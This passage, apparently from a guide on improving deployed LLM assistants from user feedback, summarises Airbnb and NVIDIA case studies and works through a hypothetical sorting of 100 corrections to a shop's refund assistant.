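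When agents recorded missing knowledge during a case instead of afterwards, their agreement with the checkers rose from 63.9% to 76.5%. Timing hardly changed the results for the other three steps. Agents may forget what they had to look up. An organization with busy staff should ask them about missing knowledge during the case and leave the other questions until later.

A stronger model gained less from the training. Helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. The trial covered only English and was too short to show whether agents would keep giving careful feedback for a year. Airbnb retrained all three models, so the final scores don't show how much of the gain in helpfulness came from better searches and how much from better writing.

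### NVIDIA's internal assistant

NVIDIA's feedback loop started with complaints instead of detailed annotations. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant for the company's more than 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven specialist components, such as one for holidays or one for company policies. The system then rephrases the question, searches for documents and writes an answer.

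In three months, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down doesn't show which part of the system failed, so the team had to work that out, much as the Databricks product has to assign each comment to a component. The team found two faults it could fix:

- **Routing.** An employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the router sent the question to the holidays component instead of the policies one. Such errors caused 26 of the 495 complaints, or 5.25%.
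- **Rephrasing.** The system expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning", although it stands for "Real Estate & Site Services". The team estimated that such errors caused 3.2% of complaints.

A language model flagged 140 possible routing errors, but people confirmed only 32 (23%), as expected from the base rates in the earlier section on guardrails. The team added the 32 corrections to 729 existing examples, removed duplicates and used 60% of the remaining 685 for training.

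| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, the original | 96% | 0.26 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned prompt | 86% | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning | 96% | 0.08 seconds |

Fine-tuning let a much smaller model do the routing, though it didn't make routing more accurate overall. Most of the small model's improvement came from the prompt alone, and fine-tuning added the last 10 points. This supports the usual advice to try the prompt first, but shows that fine-tuning can still be worthwhile for a narrow task that a company performs many times.

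The evidence for rephrasing is weaker. The team reviewed 250 complaints by hand, found 10 rephrasing errors and chose four. A larger model used these four to write 5,000 artificial examples for training and testing. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but a gap of that size on about 500 test examples could be chance. The test also measures only how well the model handles variations on those four errors. The "RESS" error comes from a missing fact, so a glossary of company abbreviations might have fixed it with much less work.

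Together, the two faults accounted for less than 10% of complaints. The faster components cut about one second from a response time of around 12 seconds. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining problems lie in searching, ranking and writing answers. They chose faults they could identify and fix, which is a sensible way to test a feedback loop, but a company that wants happier users should start with the faults that cause the most complaints.

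NVIDIA's privacy rules restricted storing complete questions and answers, which makes faults harder to diagnose because developers can't rerun the original case. Organizations with such rules could ask reviewers to record the type of fault while the conversation is still on screen. NVIDIA's team recommends releasing a new model to a small group first and having a tested way to restore the old one.

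### Sorting 100 corrections to the refund assistant

Suppose the shop collects 100 corrections to its refund assistant, each making a single change. The counts are invented, but the shop could sort real corrections the same way.

| Fault | Corrections | Chosen method | Test the fix must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents gave an old policy or none | 22 | Replace or add the document | No wrong refund period in 200 replies |
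| The search found the wrong document | 9 | Fix the search | The right document is among the results for at least 97 of 100 stored questions |
| No instruction covered the case | 14 | Add a line to the system prompt, with the reason | At least 190 of 200 replies follow it, and unrelated replies get no worse |
| The assistant ignored an instruction | 12 | Remove conflicting lines and merge overlapping ones | The same test as for a new instruction |
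| The assistant miscounted the days since purchase | 7 | Calculate the days in program code | All 100 test dates are right, including day 30, day 31 and a leap year |
| The tone was curt or clumsy | 16 | Add sample replies to the prompt and save the pairs for training | Reviewers prefer the new reply in at least 60 of 100 blind comparisons |
| The assistant promised an unapproved refund | 6 | Add a guardrail and an instruction | The guardrail catches at least 95 of 100 false promises and flags at most 10 of 2,000 good replies |
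| The correction was wrong or personal | 14 | Leave it out | A second reviewer agrees |

The size of each test limits what the shop can conclude from it. If 200 replies contain no wrong refund period, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1.5%. If the new tone were no better than the old one, reviewers would prefer it in at least 60 of 100 comparisons only about 3% of the time.

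The shop should review the 14 rejected corrections again. Suppose eight reflect one reviewer's taste, four come from a reviewer with an old copy of the policy, and two mention an inspection date that the assistant couldn't have known. The shop should give the reviewer with the old policy the current one. It could also connect the assistant to the inspection records. The last two corrections would then count as missing facts, which the shop can fix.

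The shop should consider what each fault costs, as well as how common it is, when deciding which to fix first. If a false promise costs $200 and a curt reply costs $5 in lost goodwill, the six false promises cost $1,200 and the 16 curt replies cost $80. The shop should therefore add the guardrail early. It should also correct the documents early, since it can do that the same day.

None of these corrections goes straight into training. The 16 corrections to tone are the best candidates, but they are too few. At the same rate, the shop would need a little over 300 corrections to collect 50 about tone. If it can train its model by then, it could combine SFT with DPO, since some of its reviewers will have made only partial edits. Otherwise, it can keep the best replies as examples in the prompt.

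After making the changes, the shop should run its regression tests on the whole system and then sort the next 100 corrections the same way. If 20 of them still concern the old refund period, the shop has probably missed a copy of the old policy, perhaps in an email template that the search also covers.
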